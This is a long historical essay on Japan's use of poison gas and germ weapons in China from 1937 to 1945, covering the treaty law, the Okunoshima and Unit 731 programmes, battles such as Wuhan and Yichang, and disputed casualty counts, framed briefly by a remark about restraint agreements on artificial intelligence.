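# Japanese Chemical and Biological Warfare in China, 1937–1945, and What It Implies for AI Restraint Agreements

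## What weapons did Japan have, and what law applied to them?

Japan fought a full-scale war in China from July 1937 to August 1945, and its army used poison gas there from the first weeks. *No Retaliation in Kind* (Grunden, 2017) counts more than 2,000 uses in China and a handful against the Western Allies in the Pacific. Japanese units also released plague and other diseases in Chinese cities. Yet when Japan attacked the United States and Britain in December 1941, the army ordered its field commanders not to use gas against them, according to the US Army's post-war inquiry, *Intelligence Report on Japanese Chemical Warfare* (GHQ, AFPAC, 1946). The Allied tribunal that tried Japan's leaders in Tokyo convicted nobody of gas or germ warfare.

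The episode is an unusually clear case of a country breaking a rule against an enemy that could not retaliate in kind, while obeying it with enemies that could. Any agreement among unequal parties can fail this way, and the parties to an agreement limiting artificial intelligence would be very unequal.

### War gases and masks

Few war gases are true gases. Mustard is an oily liquid, and the sneezing agents are solids that turn into fine smoke when burned. Military chemists classify war gases by what they do to the body, and the Japanese army gave each class a colour as a code name. *Ōkunoshima and Japan's Chemical Arsenal* (Doglia, 2018) lists these names.

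| Class | Main examples | Effect | Japanese code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tear gas | Chloroacetophenone | Stinging eyes, brief blindness from tears | Green |
| Sneezing and vomiting gas | Diphenylcyanoarsine | Violent sneezing, retching, chest pain | Red |
| Choking gas | Phosgene | Fluid in the lungs, often hours later | Blue |
| Blister gas | Mustard, lewisite | Burns to skin, eyes and airways | Yellow |
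| Blood gas | Hydrogen cyanide | Stops the body's cells from using oxygen | Brown |

Japanese generals used a coarser division when American officers questioned them in 1946. They classed tear gas and Red agent (diphenylcyanoarsine) as harassing agents, which disable people briefly, and mustard, lewisite and phosgene as casualty agents, which kill or do lasting injury. Their legal defence depended on this distinction and on Red agent counting as a harassing agent.

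A gas mask draws air through charcoal, which traps vapours, and through a fine filter, which traps smoke. A soldier wearing a good mask can keep fighting through tear gas, phosgene or Red smoke. Masks protect less well against mustard. They shield the eyes and lungs, but mustard droplets linger on the ground and soak through clothing to the skin. Against soldiers without masks, even a harassing agent can decide a fight, because uncontrollable retching keeps them from aiming their rifles while masked infantry advance behind the smoke.

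The Red candle was a simple device. In September 1938 a British intelligence officer in Hong Kong obtained what was probably one, which Chinese troops had captured on the Yangtze. Analysis found diphenylcyanoarsine mixed with pumice, a slow-burning mixture that gave off an irritant smoke. *Documents on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* (Wakabayashi, 1994) transcribes the American intelligence file that records the finding.

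### The rules before 1925

Governments tried to ban gas before any army had used it on a large scale. In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, adopted at the Hague peace conference of 1899, they agreed not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Read literally, this covered shells but not cylinders opened upwind or candles lit on the ground. The German army used cylinders when it began large-scale gas warfare at Ypres in Belgium in April 1915. The declaration also applied only in wars between its parties, and it ceased to apply once a state outside it joined either side.

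Japan and China were both parties to the gas declaration. The Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl, lists Japan as ratifying it in October 1900 and China in November 1904. The United States never joined.

The 1899 and 1907 Hague regulations on land warfare were wider and vaguer. Article 23(a) forbids poison, and Article 23(e) forbids arms that cause unnecessary suffering. Both articles wrote existing customs into a treaty, according to the commentary in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899*. Japan and the United States were both parties to the 1899 convention that contained these rules, the *Convention between the United States of America and Certain Powers*. The regulations do not name gas, so a government could dispute whether gas was poison.

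*The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders 2025) describes how five powers, including Japan, tried to ban gas warfare outright at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, after the First World War. The conference's sub-committee on gas thought a ban unworkable because nobody could supervise research and industry needed several of the same chemicals in peacetime. It thought the only practicable rule was one against gassing cities and other large groups of non-combatants. The American delegation overrode the sub-committee, and the conference put a full ban into a treaty that also restricted submarines. France objected to the submarine clauses and refused to ratify, so the treaty never came into force. Its article on gas served as a draft for the next attempt at a ban.

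### The Geneva Protocol

That attempt came in June 1925, when governments meeting in Geneva to regulate the arms trade adopted a separate agreement, the Geneva Protocol (1925). It repeats the Washington text's condemnation of gas and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", and extends the ban to germ weapons. The parties "agree to be bound as between themselves".

Much of the treaty's weakness lies in those last words. Zanders reads them as making the Protocol a contract, so that if one belligerent breaks it, the other may retaliate with the same weapons. A party also owes nothing under it to an enemy that has not joined or is not a recognised state, such as a colony or a rebel force. Japan's first recorded use of gas was against such an enemy. Doglia reports that in 1930 the garrison in Taiwan, then a Japanese colony, bombed rebels at Wushe with prussic acid, phosgene and mustard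 without approval from Tokyo.

The Protocol bans only the use of these weapons. A state could research, make and store as much gas as it liked, and had to do so to be able to retaliate. NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, notes that the treaty has no verification mechanism and that compliance is voluntary. The treaty also sets no penalty for a breach. When China complained in 1938, it had to go to the League of Nations, which passed resolutions.

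Many governments then included the contractual reading in their ratifications. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the Protocol would cease to bind them if an enemy, or an enemy's ally, violated it. NTI concludes that such reservations, together with the contractual form, turned the ban into a promise not to strike first. This was tolerable for a country with a large chemical industry, which could threaten to answer an attack with the same type of weapon, but a country without one had no means of using its right to retaliate.

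### Who was bound in 1937

| | 1899 gas declaration | Signed Geneva Protocol | Bound by Geneva Protocol from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Ratified 6 October 1900 | 17 June 1925 | 21 May 1970 |
| China | Ratified 21 November 1904 | Did not sign | 24 August 1929 |
| United States | Never joined | 17 June 1925 | 10 April 1975 |

Historians and official lists often confuse these dates. Signing a treaty announces an intention. Under the Protocol's terms, a state becomes bound only when it deposits its ratification, and then only towards other states that have done the same. Japan's delegate and two Americans signed at Geneva, but neither government ratified for more than forty years. China left its signature line blank and joined later by accession, the route for states that did not sign at the start. Overheid.nl's entry for the Protocol, which supplies the dates in the last column, lists China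 as signing in 1925 and the United States as signing in 1975. The signature lines on the treaty show that both dates are wrong.

When the war began, the Geneva Protocol did not bind Japan, and China, though a party, owed Japan nothing under it. *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* (Tsuneishi 2005) calls the germ attacks on Chinese cities a direct violation of the Protocol. That is wrong as a statement about treaty obligations, however one judges the attacks.

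The 1899 declaration still applied between Japan and China, at least to gas shells, and so did the old rule against poison. Customary law may also have prohibited gas. The Protocol's preamble states that civilised opinion had already condemned the use of gas and that most powers had renounced it by treaty, and Zanders notes that most states and lawyers today regard the ban as binding on everyone. It is less clear whether it already was by 1937, because many governments had reserved the right to use gas and were keeping stocks of it. The legal case against germ warfare was weaker. The drafters at Geneva spoke of *extending* the prohibition to it, which suggests that they did not think the earlier gas treaties covered it.

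A stricter treaty obligation cannot explain why Japan used gas against Chinese troops but not American ones. As the table shows, before Pearl Harbor the 1899 declaration bound Japan in its war with China, while no gas treaty was in force between Japan and the United States. Read literally, the declaration lapsed in December 1941 because the United States, which was not a party to it, had joined China's side. Even then, Japan had no greater treaty obligation to the Americans than to the Chinese.

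### The Japanese programme

Japanese interest in gas began with the news of Ypres. Koizumi Chikahiko, an army surgeon who studied industrial toxins, pressed for a Japanese arsenal from 1915, and in 1917 the Army Medical College built a laboratory for his work. GHQ, AFPAC dates army research from 1919, when a new Army Institute of Scientific Research took over the programme. Between 1925 and 1927, Walter Metzner, a student of the German gas pioneer Fritz Haber, taught army and navy scientists. A figure Doglia cites shows the attraction of gas: a ton of mustard caused 36.4 casualties, compared with 4.9 for a ton of ordinary ammunition.

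In 1927 the army took over Okunoshima, an island in the Inland Sea near Hiroshima, about four kilometres around. It was remote enough for secrecy but only a short boat ride from the mainland. The gas plant there began production in May 1929. Grunden writes that it made tear gas and mustard gas from the start, while Doglia dates regular mustard production to 1936. At its peak the plant could make 200 tons of mustard a month, 80 tons of Red agent, 50 tons each of lewisite and hydrogen cyanide, and a little tear gas.

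Actual output fell far short of that. Doglia puts the island's total production from 1931 to 1945 at 6,616 tons, about what it could have made in seventeen months at peak capacity. Britain made five times as much gas as Japan, Germany ten times and the United States twenty times. With so small an arsenal, Japan would have been poorly equipped for a gas war against any of the great powers.

After production began, the army opened a chemical warfare school at Narashino, east of Tokyo, in August 1933. The school trained 225 men in its first year and 1,371 in 1941. A 1936 military textbook presented gas as a humane weapon that weakened an enemy without killing him. According to Grunden, every Japanese soldier received some chemical warfare training, not just specialists, but the army and navy never set up a single body to run the whole effort.

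The biological programme was largely the work of the army doctor Ishii Shiro. Tsuneishi repeats a story that the signing of the Geneva Protocol first convinced Ishii that Japan needed germ weapons. After two years visiting laboratories in Europe and America, he persuaded the army to open a research laboratory in Tokyo in 1932. Ishii also wanted human subjects, and Japan's seizure of Manchuria, in north-eastern China, gave him a place to experiment on them in secret. In the autumn of 1933, a detachment of about ten doctors, all using false names, began experimenting on people at Beiyinhe, a village about 100 kilometres south of Harbin.

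The army made the detachment a regular unit in 1936. Its official name was the Epidemic Prevention and Water Supply Department of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force in Manchuria, but it is better known as Unit 731. Its permanent base at Pingfan, outside Harbin, was ready in the autumn of 1939. By then Ishii had sister units in Beijing, Nanjing and Guangzhou, and the network employed 10,045 people.

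### China's defences

China's army had no gas weapons, and its soldiers often lacked masks, Grunden writes. GHQ, AFPAC found that in October 1937, three months into the war, the Japanese army set up a field laboratory in Shanghai to gather intelligence on how well China had prepared for gas. According to a Japanese training manual of April 1939, Chinese masks were of poor quality, many soldiers had none, and those who had them often did not know how to use them. Some troops made their own by wrapping powdered charcoal or pebbles in cloth, according to a history by the Chinese military researcher Chi Hsueh-jen, cited in Wakabayashi's *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* (1992). Japanese planners therefore knew early on that even their mildest agents would work against most Chinese soldiers and that China could not retaliate with gas.

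### Timeline of the war

The dates for gas and germ warfare below follow Grunden, Tsuneishi and GHQ, AFPAC.

- **September 1931:** Japanese troops invaded Manchuria, where Japan set up the puppet state of Manchukuo the next year.
- **7 July 1937:** A clash at the Marco Polo Bridge near Beijing opened full-scale war. The first Chinese report of gas followed on 18 July.
- **December 1937:** Nanjing, then China's capital, fell.
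- **May 1938:** Japanese forces used tear gas and Red agent in the Xuzhou campaign, and again later that year in the advance on Hankou.
- **August 1939:** Ishii's men put typhoid and other germs into a river during a border war with the Soviet Union at Nomonhan.
- **27 October 1940:** Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on Ningbo.
- **October 1941:** Japanese troops fired gas shells for hours to hold Yichang against a Chinese attack.
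- **December 1941:** Japan attacked the United States and the British Empire.
- **1942:** Japanese units spread cholera and other diseases in the Zhejiang campaign. In June President Roosevelt threatened retaliation in kind if Japan went on using gas against China.
- **Summer 1944:** The Japanese army withdrew its gas munitions from front-line troops.
- **15 August 1945:** Japan announced its surrender, and its government ordered the destruction of military records.

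## How did Japan use gas in China?

The Japanese army began using gas in China as an experiment and came to rely on it within a year. Army documents that the historians Awaya Kentaro and Yoshimi Yoshiaki analysed in the 1980s show that units used gas soon after the Marco Polo Bridge clash of July 1937. According to Wakabayashi, these early uses were tests and practice for an expected war with the Soviet Union. Many field commanders objected because they thought gas demeaning and feared that their troops would become dependent on it. By the spring of 1938, Chinese resistance was so stubborn that the army set these objections aside.

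### From tear gas to mustard

Japanese troops probably used tear gas first. By May 1938 they were also using Red agent, and a plan from June 1938 shows how carefully they prepared. Chinese soldiers found the plan, marked "burn after use", on the body of a Japanese officer near Anqing, on the Yangtze. A translation survives in the American intelligence file that Wakabayashi transcribed. Eight sections of five men were to carry the cylinders forward, take hourly wind reports and attack only if the wind blew from an easterly direction.

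China filed the plan with the League of Nations as proof that Japan was using chlorine, because its translators took "green gas" to mean chlorine. *Description of the ACW*, a modern guide by Japan's Cabinet Office to the weapons left in China, confirms that green was actually the code for tear gas. The mistake makes the plan more credible, since a forger trying to prove the use of chlorine is unlikely to have chosen the real code for a milder gas. The plan also called for hundreds of cylinders of a second, unnamed gas, which may have been Red agent.

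Sources disagree about when the army moved on to casualty agents. In the autumn of 1937, doctors at a Red Cross hospital in Nanjing certified that three or four soldiers from the Shanghai front had been injured by mustard gas. But ten days had passed since the alleged attack, and a British naval doctor who saw the men thought their condition "might have been scabies".

The evidence from July 1938 is much better. After fighting at Matang, on the Yangtze, a British doctor named H. Talbot examined 19 sick soldiers in Nanchang. Seventeen had damaged lungs and eight had skin ulcers. One had lost both eyes, and two had lost one eye each. Of the four to five thousand wounded men Talbot had seen in hospitals, only one outside this group had an eye complaint. He attributed the injuries to a mustard-type gas. M. E. Barker of the US Chemical Warfare Service read the report in Washington and thought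 lewisite more likely, because mustard seldom blinds. Barker concluded that the Japanese were running a small field test "using the Chinese for test animals".

Japanese records show that the army ordered the use of blister agents in China and that its troops fired them. On 13 May 1939, Imperial General Headquarters, Japan's supreme command, issued Army Directive 452, which told field units to "employ special material yellow and study its operational value". Yellow meant mustard or lewisite, both blister agents. The Japan Times (2019) describes a battle report by a unit that used Yellow shells, apparently that summer. The unit fired 31 Red shells at a machine-gun position on 6 July, 60 Red and 28 Yellow on 17 July, and 140 Red and 20 Yellow the next day. It rated the Yellow shells "extremely effective". The historian Matsuno Seiya calls the report the first confirmed record of Japanese ground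 troops using a blister agent in China.

Grunden's chapter in *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (edited by Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017) quotes a US summary that found no proof that Japan used lethal gas before the autumn of 1939 and called its use definite only from the summer of 1941. The American officials who compiled the summary probably had not seen the Japanese orders. The safest reading is that the army tried casualty agents in 1938, authorised them in writing in 1939 and was using them in major battles by 1941.

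### Who gave the orders?

On paper, Japanese forces could use gas only with a directive from Imperial General Headquarters, the supreme command. This was the first rule in the gas manual that Colonel Yokoyama Takeshige, a former assistant commandant of the army's chemical warfare school, reconstructed from memory for the Americans in 1946.

General Hata Shunroku's testimony shows that this rule did little to restrain troops in the field. Hata commanded the army in central China for most of 1938 and all Japanese forces in China proper from 1941. He told American interrogators that headquarters had authorised gas "in each case" and that there was "no blanket authority". But minutes later, in the transcript that Grunden quotes, he said of the milder agents, "Tear gas could be used at any time. No specific permission was necessary." He said the same of sneezing gas, which his men could use "without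 stopping". He recalled very good results, because most Chinese soldiers had no masks and would break and run.

The two answers are consistent if Tokyo had given standing permission for tear gas and Red agent but controlled casualty agents separately. Directive 452 supports this explanation. So does an order of July 1940, when the emperor approved a request to let the commander in south China use poison gas, according to Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005). Hata could not offer this explanation himself because he denied that the army had used casualty agents at all.

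How far the emperor was involved is less certain. GHQ, AFPAC concluded that the chief of the Army General Staff authorised gas against the Chinese, "probably without the prior concurrence of the Emperor". That finding rested mostly on interviews with officers who feared prosecution and had good reason to shield him. Wakabayashi reports that Japanese historians generally believe the high command normally issued directives of this type with the emperor's knowledge and approval. That practice, together with the 1940 approval, makes the American finding hard to accept, though it does not prove that he approved Directive 452, whose original is missing from the archive in Tokyo.

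General Kawabe Masakazu told the interrogators less. He had been chief of staff in central China from February 1938 to January 1939, the period of the heaviest Red agent attacks described below. In his first interview he denied knowing of any chemical weapons in China. A month later he conceded that troops had used "special smoke", the army's name for the Red candle. When asked about a battle in which they had lit six or seven thousand candles, he said he did not remember. He said of mustard, lewisite and phosgene, "No one had it." Yet GHQ, AFPAC lists a field gas section of 119 men that was formed in China in 1937 and was active until the end of the war. The section used portable sprayers and candles to spread blister gas and smoke.

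### Wuhan, 1938

The campaign for Wuhan, a group of three cities on the middle Yangtze, shows how routine Red agent had become. Deng and Evans (1997), in *Social and Environmental Aspects of Abandoned Chemical Weapons in China*, count more than 375 chemical attacks between 20 August and 12 November 1938, or over four a day. Two Japanese armies used over 9,000 mortar rounds and 43,000 toxic smoke candles, an average of more than a hundred candles per attack.

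The Japanese army described some of these attacks in a top-secret training manual of April 1939, which GHQ, AFPAC translated. Officers first surveyed the ground and the wind. They preferred dawn, when cool air near the ground can trap smoke and keep it low. Soldiers then carried the candles forward, which took a night for a line with two candles per metre, and lit them as close to the Chinese positions as they could. The infantry put on masks and followed the smoke in quickly, because Chinese soldiers who fled a cloud soon came back once it had cleared.

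On 22 August a battalion attacking along the Yangtze lit 600 candles at 6.30 in the morning, and the heavy Chinese fire soon stopped. By noon the battalion had advanced about four kilometres with two men slightly wounded. The manual records "a large number of gas casualties" among the Chinese troops, who had no protection of any kind. Two weeks later another battalion used 95 candles to take a hill position and had three men wounded. Later in the campaign, a regiment crossing flooded country on the way to Hankou bombarded the far bank with ordinary shells for half an hour but still met machine-gun fire. Mortars then fired about 80 special smoke shells in under three minutes. The machine-gun fire stopped, and the first boats landed with one man wounded.

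Japanese troops could also use gas to drive enemy soldiers out of cover so that conventional weapons could kill them. In one of the manual's examples, ordinary shells had failed to silence Chinese artillery hidden in a wood. Ten rounds of special smoke then drove the crews into the open, where Japanese mountain guns "annihilated them with ordinary shrapnel shells".

These are teaching examples, chosen mostly to show successes, but two describe failures. One commander lit his candles in the middle of the day, when warm rising air carried the smoke away. In the other, the cloud was good but the infantry would not follow it. Even allowing for this selection, the casualty figures explain why officers who had once found gas demeaning changed their minds. They were often outnumbered, and against men without masks a few hundred candles could spare them an assault with heavy losses.

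### Yichang, October 1941

In October 1941 the Japanese army used gas to avoid a defeat at Yichang, a city on the Yangtze in western Hubei, nearly a thousand kilometres inland. Chinese troops attacked uphill against the Japanese strongpoints around the city and broke through. The Japanese responded by firing gas shells from the rear and flanks. Grunden describes a three-day battle, beginning on 8 October, with more than four hours of gas shelling and over 300 gas bombs dropped from the air. Awaya and Yoshimi, working from Japanese records, agree that only the last-minute use of gas prevented a disastrous defeat.

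The American military attaché in Chongqing, China's wartime capital, called the first reports of gas attacks vague and unreliable, and Japan denied them. Then Jack Belden, an American correspondent whom the embassy trusted, came back from the front. Time reported that he had seen men with blisters as large as tennis balls, and one Chinese division estimated its gas casualties at up to a third of its strength.

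Nobody established which gases the Japanese fired. Chinese accounts described a dark fluid that smelled of flowers or rotting fruit. Some victims lost consciousness at once, while others blistered and died hours later. The Chemical Warfare Service in Washington thought that lewisite alone could account for all this, since it acts faster than mustard. One of the service's officers later investigated in China, confirmed mustard and tear gas, and found some evidence of lewisite. A mixture of mustard and lewisite is quite likely, because several unexploded Japanese bombs found at about that time contained both.

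The same officer counted 1,600 casualties, of whom 600 died. A Chinese military spokesman had given about 1,350 casualties and 750 deaths. By either count, more than a third of the casualties died, a far higher share than usual.

### Beitan, May 1942

The third case took place in north China, where the Japanese army fought Communist guerrillas through what the Chinese called "Three-All" campaigns: burn all, kill all, loot all. Deng and Evans write that on 28 May 1942, troops used choking agents to kill more than 800 people hiding in tunnels under the village of Beitan, in Hebei province.

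In the open, toxic smoke thins out within minutes and people can run from it. In a tunnel it stays, and anyone who remains breathes it until the air clears or they die. The Japanese army had known this for years. In October 1938, during its landing in south China, soldiers of the 55th Infantry Regiment climbed onto Chinese pillboxes, dropped smoke candles down the ventilators and plugged the openings with mud. The 1939 manual recommends this method and describes the men inside as "writhing on the floor".

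The phrase "choking agents" may therefore mean phosgene, or it may only describe how people died. Red candles could have killed people the same way in a sealed tunnel. A Chinese court later tried a Japanese officer for ordering the use of poison gas in north China that same month. *Poison Gas in World War II* cites a 1998 news agency report that *Mainichi*, a Japanese newspaper, had obtained Foreign Ministry papers on the trial. The date and region match Beitan, but that doesn't prove the trial concerned this village.

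### How many attacks and casualties?

Wakabayashi sets out the two main counts of Japan's gas use that historians work from. The Chinese Nationalist government compiled one by 1946, almost entirely from battles fought by its own regular army. Chi Hsueh-jen published the other in 1991, adding Chinese army telegrams and statements by Japanese prisoners of war.

| Count | Uses of gas | Casualties | Casualties per use |
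|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalist government, 1946 | 1,312 | 36,968 | 28.2 |
| Chi, regular Chinese forces | 1,668 | about 47,000 | 28.2 |
| Chi, anti-guerrilla operations | 423 | about 33,000 | 78.0 |
| Chi, total | 2,091 | about 80,000 | 38.3 |

A third figure, 26,968, appears in the papers of the Tokyo prosecutors. A Chinese records officer gave it to them in 1946 as the number injured, along with 2,086 deaths and 1,312 uses of gas. The Nationalist count has the same number of uses but 36,968 casualties, a figure that differs only in its first digit. Leaving out the dead does not explain the gap, since injured and dead together come to 29,054. Somebody almost certainly miscopied a digit, and later historians have used 36,968.

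Judging by the table, Chi's count also seems less independent than it looks. His average for regular troops matches the 1946 average to within a thousandth of a casualty per attack. An additional 356 attacks from different sources would be very unlikely to produce the same average. Chi, or somebody he relied on, probably found records of more attacks and multiplied their number by the old average. If so, the 47,000 is an estimate, and the two counts do not confirm each other.

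The figure of 78 casualties per attack in anti-guerrilla operations cannot have come from the same multiplication. Attacks in these operations may really have caused more casualties, because villagers and guerrillas had even fewer masks than the regular army, some sheltered in tunnels, and many were civilians with no training in what to do. But the gap could also come from how attacks were recorded. A regular army reports small gas attacks up its chain of command, while villagers may remember only the attack that killed dozens. The Chinese army, which published Chi's book, also descends from the Communist forces that fought these campaigns.

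To bring the rate down from 78 to 28, Chi would have to have overstated the casualties almost threefold or missed about 750 attacks in which nobody was hurt. Either error is possible in a guerrilla war, so the exact ratio deserves little trust, but the higher rate is probably real. Chi's figures also do not support Wakabayashi's later statement that Communist troops and civilians made up almost eighty per cent of the victims, since they make up about 41 per cent in Chi's count.

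Deaths are even harder to count. In the 1946 figures, about one casualty in eighteen died. Deng and Evans give 10,000 deaths among 80,000 casualties, or one in eight. If the American officer was right about Yichang, that battle alone accounts for more than a quarter of the 2,086 deaths in the 1946 count, which suggests that the count missed many others. Awaya gives another reason for the low numbers. Japanese troops often used gas to disable men before killing them with bayonets, swords or bullets, and those deaths would not look like gas deaths.

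The totals also leave out, or at least do not list separately, the prisoners on whom the Japanese tested gas. Chi records 39 cases of such experiments, in which about 3,000 people died.

### Was Red agent only police tear gas?

Chi could identify the type of gas in 671 attacks. In 125 of them, about 19 per cent, it was mustard or another lethal agent. Most of the rest involved the milder agents, so much of the legal case against Japan depends on how one classifies Red agent.

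Hata told interrogators that the army defined poison gas as gas that "kills or has a permanent disabling effect", and that Red agent did neither. Kawabe held that the treaties "did not cover special smoke". Tojo Hideki, the wartime prime minister, compared it to what police forces used. As late as 1985, Fukuda Masaki, a graduate of the army's chemical warfare school and by then second in command of its post-war successor, maintained that Red agent was not strictly a toxic gas and that the army had used it as Western countries use gas for riot control.

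Some evidence supports the argument. Most people who breathed Red agent in the open recovered. Papers Past's *Jap. Gas Equipment* reports that even a Chinese general, showing captured canisters to Allied observers in December 1943, said the most violent gas the Japanese had used in Hunan disabled men for an hour or more and that he knew of no deaths.

The Japanese army's own manual of April 1939 is the best evidence against Tojo's claim that panic and inexperience caused the deaths among soldiers exposed to special smoke. According to its chapter on Chinese defences, the smoke made some badly affected soldiers bleed from the nose and mouth, and they "died from asphyxiation". The chapter attributes these deaths to contact with the smoke. A separate entry describes men who suffocated because they had left the lid on a mask canister or pressed their faces into the ground.

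The special smoke was probably not tear gas, although GHQ, AFPAC believed that the army used the name for both agents. The manual's examples of attacks on pillboxes list the two separately, with seven special smoke candles and two tear gas candles in the largest attack. Hata's army knew that the gas had killed people, so by his own definition it was a poison gas, at least at high concentrations. Whether it harassed or killed depended on dose and shelter, and the troops controlled both when they plugged a ventilator with mud.

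The generals also invented the definition themselves. The 1899 declaration covers "deleterious" gases as well as asphyxiating ones, and a gas can be deleterious, meaning harmful, without killing anyone. Read literally, the declaration applied to Red shells but not to candles. Most of the Red agent used at Wuhan came from candles, so it fell outside the one gas treaty that clearly bound Japan, though none of the generals gave this reason. Wakabayashi goes too far in saying that treaties Japan had pledged to uphold plainly prohibited the gas. The older ban on poison and the emerging customary rule might have covered the candles, but both were open to argument in 1938.

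The comparison with the police is weaker than the argument from the treaties. Police use tear gas to make a crowd leave, and people who leave are safe. The Japanese army used Red agent to let its infantry reach men who could not shoot back.

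## How did Japan use biological weapons in China?

Unlike gas, germ weapons never became routine for the Japanese army in China. Tsuneishi regards most of the germ attacks as field trials. Ishii's units carried out the best-documented attacks between 1940 and 1942, against cities and in contested countryside. The evidence is thinner than for gas, partly because the army destroyed Unit 731's main building and much of its paperwork in August 1945, and partly because plague and cholera also break out naturally. Death counts for the city of Changde range from under ten to 7,643. Chinese state media put the national death toll above 300,000.

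### Unit 731 and its sister units

At the end of 1939, almost half of the network's staff worked at its two centres, the Tokyo laboratory and Pingfan. Most of the rest belonged to the three sister units in Chinese cities or to smaller field units. The Nanjing unit was the forward base for the attacks in central China. The army added Unit 9420 in Singapore in March 1942. A separate organisation at Changchun, Unit 100, worked on animal diseases.

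Unit 731 really did the water-supply work that its official name described. Tsuchiya (2005), a philosopher at Osaka City University, writes that Ishii sent teams to provide clean water for Japanese troops during the battles for Beijing and Shanghai in 1937. The next year the army created water units for 18 divisions and put Unit 731 officers in charge. This work won Ishii support among army leaders and gave his men an innocent reason to be wherever the army went.

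Army doctors did all the early research. In the spring of 1938, eight university scientists from Kyoto joined them, including three pathologists and two physiologists, and a second group followed within a year. Professors at the imperial universities in Tokyo and Kyoto also did contract research for the network in their own laboratories. Many of Japan's leading medical scientists therefore had some connection with it.

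### Experiments on prisoners

The military police supplied Unit 731 with prisoners under a procedure called "special transfer". Most were Chinese, with some Russians, Mongolians and Koreans. The police had arrested them as spies or resisters, and the army meant to execute them without trial. Staff called the prisoners *maruta*, or "logs", and identified them only by number. Sixteen prisoners had escaped from the first site at Beiyinhe in September 1934, so the army built a much stronger prison at Pingfan, inside the courtyard of the main building. Tsuchiya writes that no prisoner left it alive.

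The doctors infected prisoners with plague, cholera, typhoid and other diseases to study how each one developed, and cut some of them open while they were alive. They also tested vaccines, froze prisoners' limbs to study frostbite and exposed people to mustard gas. At a proving ground at Anda, north-west of Harbin, they tied prisoners to stakes for weapons tests.

Some of the evidence comes from the doctors' own scientific papers. In 1944 Kitano Masaji, then commander of Unit 731, and colleagues published a study of epidemic haemorrhagic fever, a disease that damages the kidneys. They described their subject as an "ape" with a fever of 39.4°C. Tsuchiya points out that this is a normal temperature for an ape, and that the same researchers reported elsewhere that the disease does not give apes a fever. The "ape" was almost certainly a person, and Kasahara Shiro, a co-author, later admitted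 to deadly experiments. Yoshimura Hisato, who ran the frostbite research, published some of his results in English in a Japanese journal in the early 1950s. His subjects included a baby, whom he first tested three days after birth.

Other Japanese doctors in China did similar things. In early 1941 an army surgeon from Datong took eight Chinese prisoners on an expedition to Inner Mongolia, where his team used them for frostbite tests, practice surgery and blood transfusions before killing them all. The team's report records the prisoners' names and the programme of a memorial service that the surgeons held for them. Evidence about such units is still emerging, as Pons reported in the French newspaper Le Monde (*In Japan, newly released archives reveal the scale of human experimentation*, 2025).

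When the Soviet Union invaded Manchuria in August 1945, the staff at Pingfan killed the remaining prisoners, burned the bodies and threw the remains into the Songhua river. Most of the staff then escaped to Japan.

### How many prisoners died?

The usual estimate of deaths at Unit 731 is 3,000. It comes mainly from Kawashima Kiyoshi, a major general who had headed one of the unit's divisions and whom a Soviet court tried at Khabarovsk in 1949. Kawashima testified that at least 3,000 people died at Pingfan between 1940 and 1945. He also said that 400 to 600 prisoners arrived each year, or 2,000 to 3,000 over five years, so his minimum death toll equals his highest figure for arrivals. His other figures are plausible. He estimated that the cells held 200 to 300 people at a time, so with 600 arrivals a year the average prisoner would have survived for four to six months.

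Xinmin Weekly (2021), a Shanghai magazine, takes a second argument for the figure of 3,000 from a book by the Japanese novelist Morimura Seiichi. According to Morimura, from 1939 the unit numbered its prisoners in two series, neither of which went above 1,500. Two complete series would make 3,000, but the second may have been incomplete when the war ended. Morimura's method therefore gives a maximum for those years, while Kawashima claimed to be giving a minimum, so the two estimates agree less closely than they appear to. Neither covers the earlier victims or those who died at other units.

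Tsuneishi's figure of 850 is much better documented. He compiled it from a 1947 report by two American investigators, Edwin Hill and Joseph Victor, and from a list of specimens that a Unit 731 pathologist took back to Japan in July 1943. The most common causes of death were plague, cholera and haemorrhagic fever.

Some of the 850 were probably not victims of experiments, though Tsuneishi treats them all as such. Sixty-six came from a plague epidemic in Changchun, then called Shinkyo. Matsumura's *The Shinkyo and Nong'an Plague Epidemic (1940) and Unit 731* examines what the unit learned there after the army sent it to contain the disease, including data it took from patients and the dead. Those 66 people probably died in the outbreak, not in the unit's cells. Another 30 are listed under "suicide". Without the Changchun cases, the list documents at most 784 deaths from experiments.

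The count of about 800 also omits the last two years of the war, the tests at Anda and anyone whose organs the pathologist did not keep. At Kawashima's rate of 600 a year, about 2,100 prisoners would have died between January 1940 and July 1943, and specimens could plausibly have survived from only a third of them. The count is therefore compatible with the estimate of 3,000. The count is close to a proven minimum, and the estimate is reasonable but rests largely on one man's testimony.

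### Ningbo, October 1940

On the morning of 27 October 1940, a Japanese aircraft circled Ningbo, a port south of Shanghai. The local newspapers reported only that it had dropped propaganda leaflets. Two days later someone in the city centre fell ill, and by 2 November more than ten people had died with high fevers. Hospital tests confirmed plague. The authorities sealed off the district, isolated the sick and eventually burned the area down. The last two victims died on 2 December.

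The most thorough study of the evidence is *An Examination of "Enemy Planes Spreading Poison" in the 1940 Ningbo Plague* (2020), by the Chinese historian Zhou Donghua. Zhou read the city's newspapers day by day and found that they first linked the plague to aircraft on 3 December. In January 1941 the county magistrate told government investigators that the plane of 27 October had also scattered wheat, some of which later sprouted in the plague district. By then people already suspected an attack, so their memories are weak evidence. Provincial health officials dated the wheat to 22 October, when the newspapers recorded no raid on the city.

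Two Japanese documents make the case much stronger. The first is the work diary of Imoto Kumao, an operations officer in Nanjing, who discussed Ningbo as a target on 10 and 18 September and noted on 7 October that there had been six attacks so far. The second is a December 1943 paper by Kaneko Jun'ichi, an army doctor in Ishii's network, which a researcher found decades later in Japan's national library. It lists a plague attack on Ningbo on 27 October 1940. In *Germ Warfare by Unit 731 and Wartime and Post-war Medicine*, Matsumura (2013) used the doctoral theses of Kaneko and a colleague, Takahashi Masahiko, to show that the unit attacked more than ten places in China with plague between 1940 and 1942.

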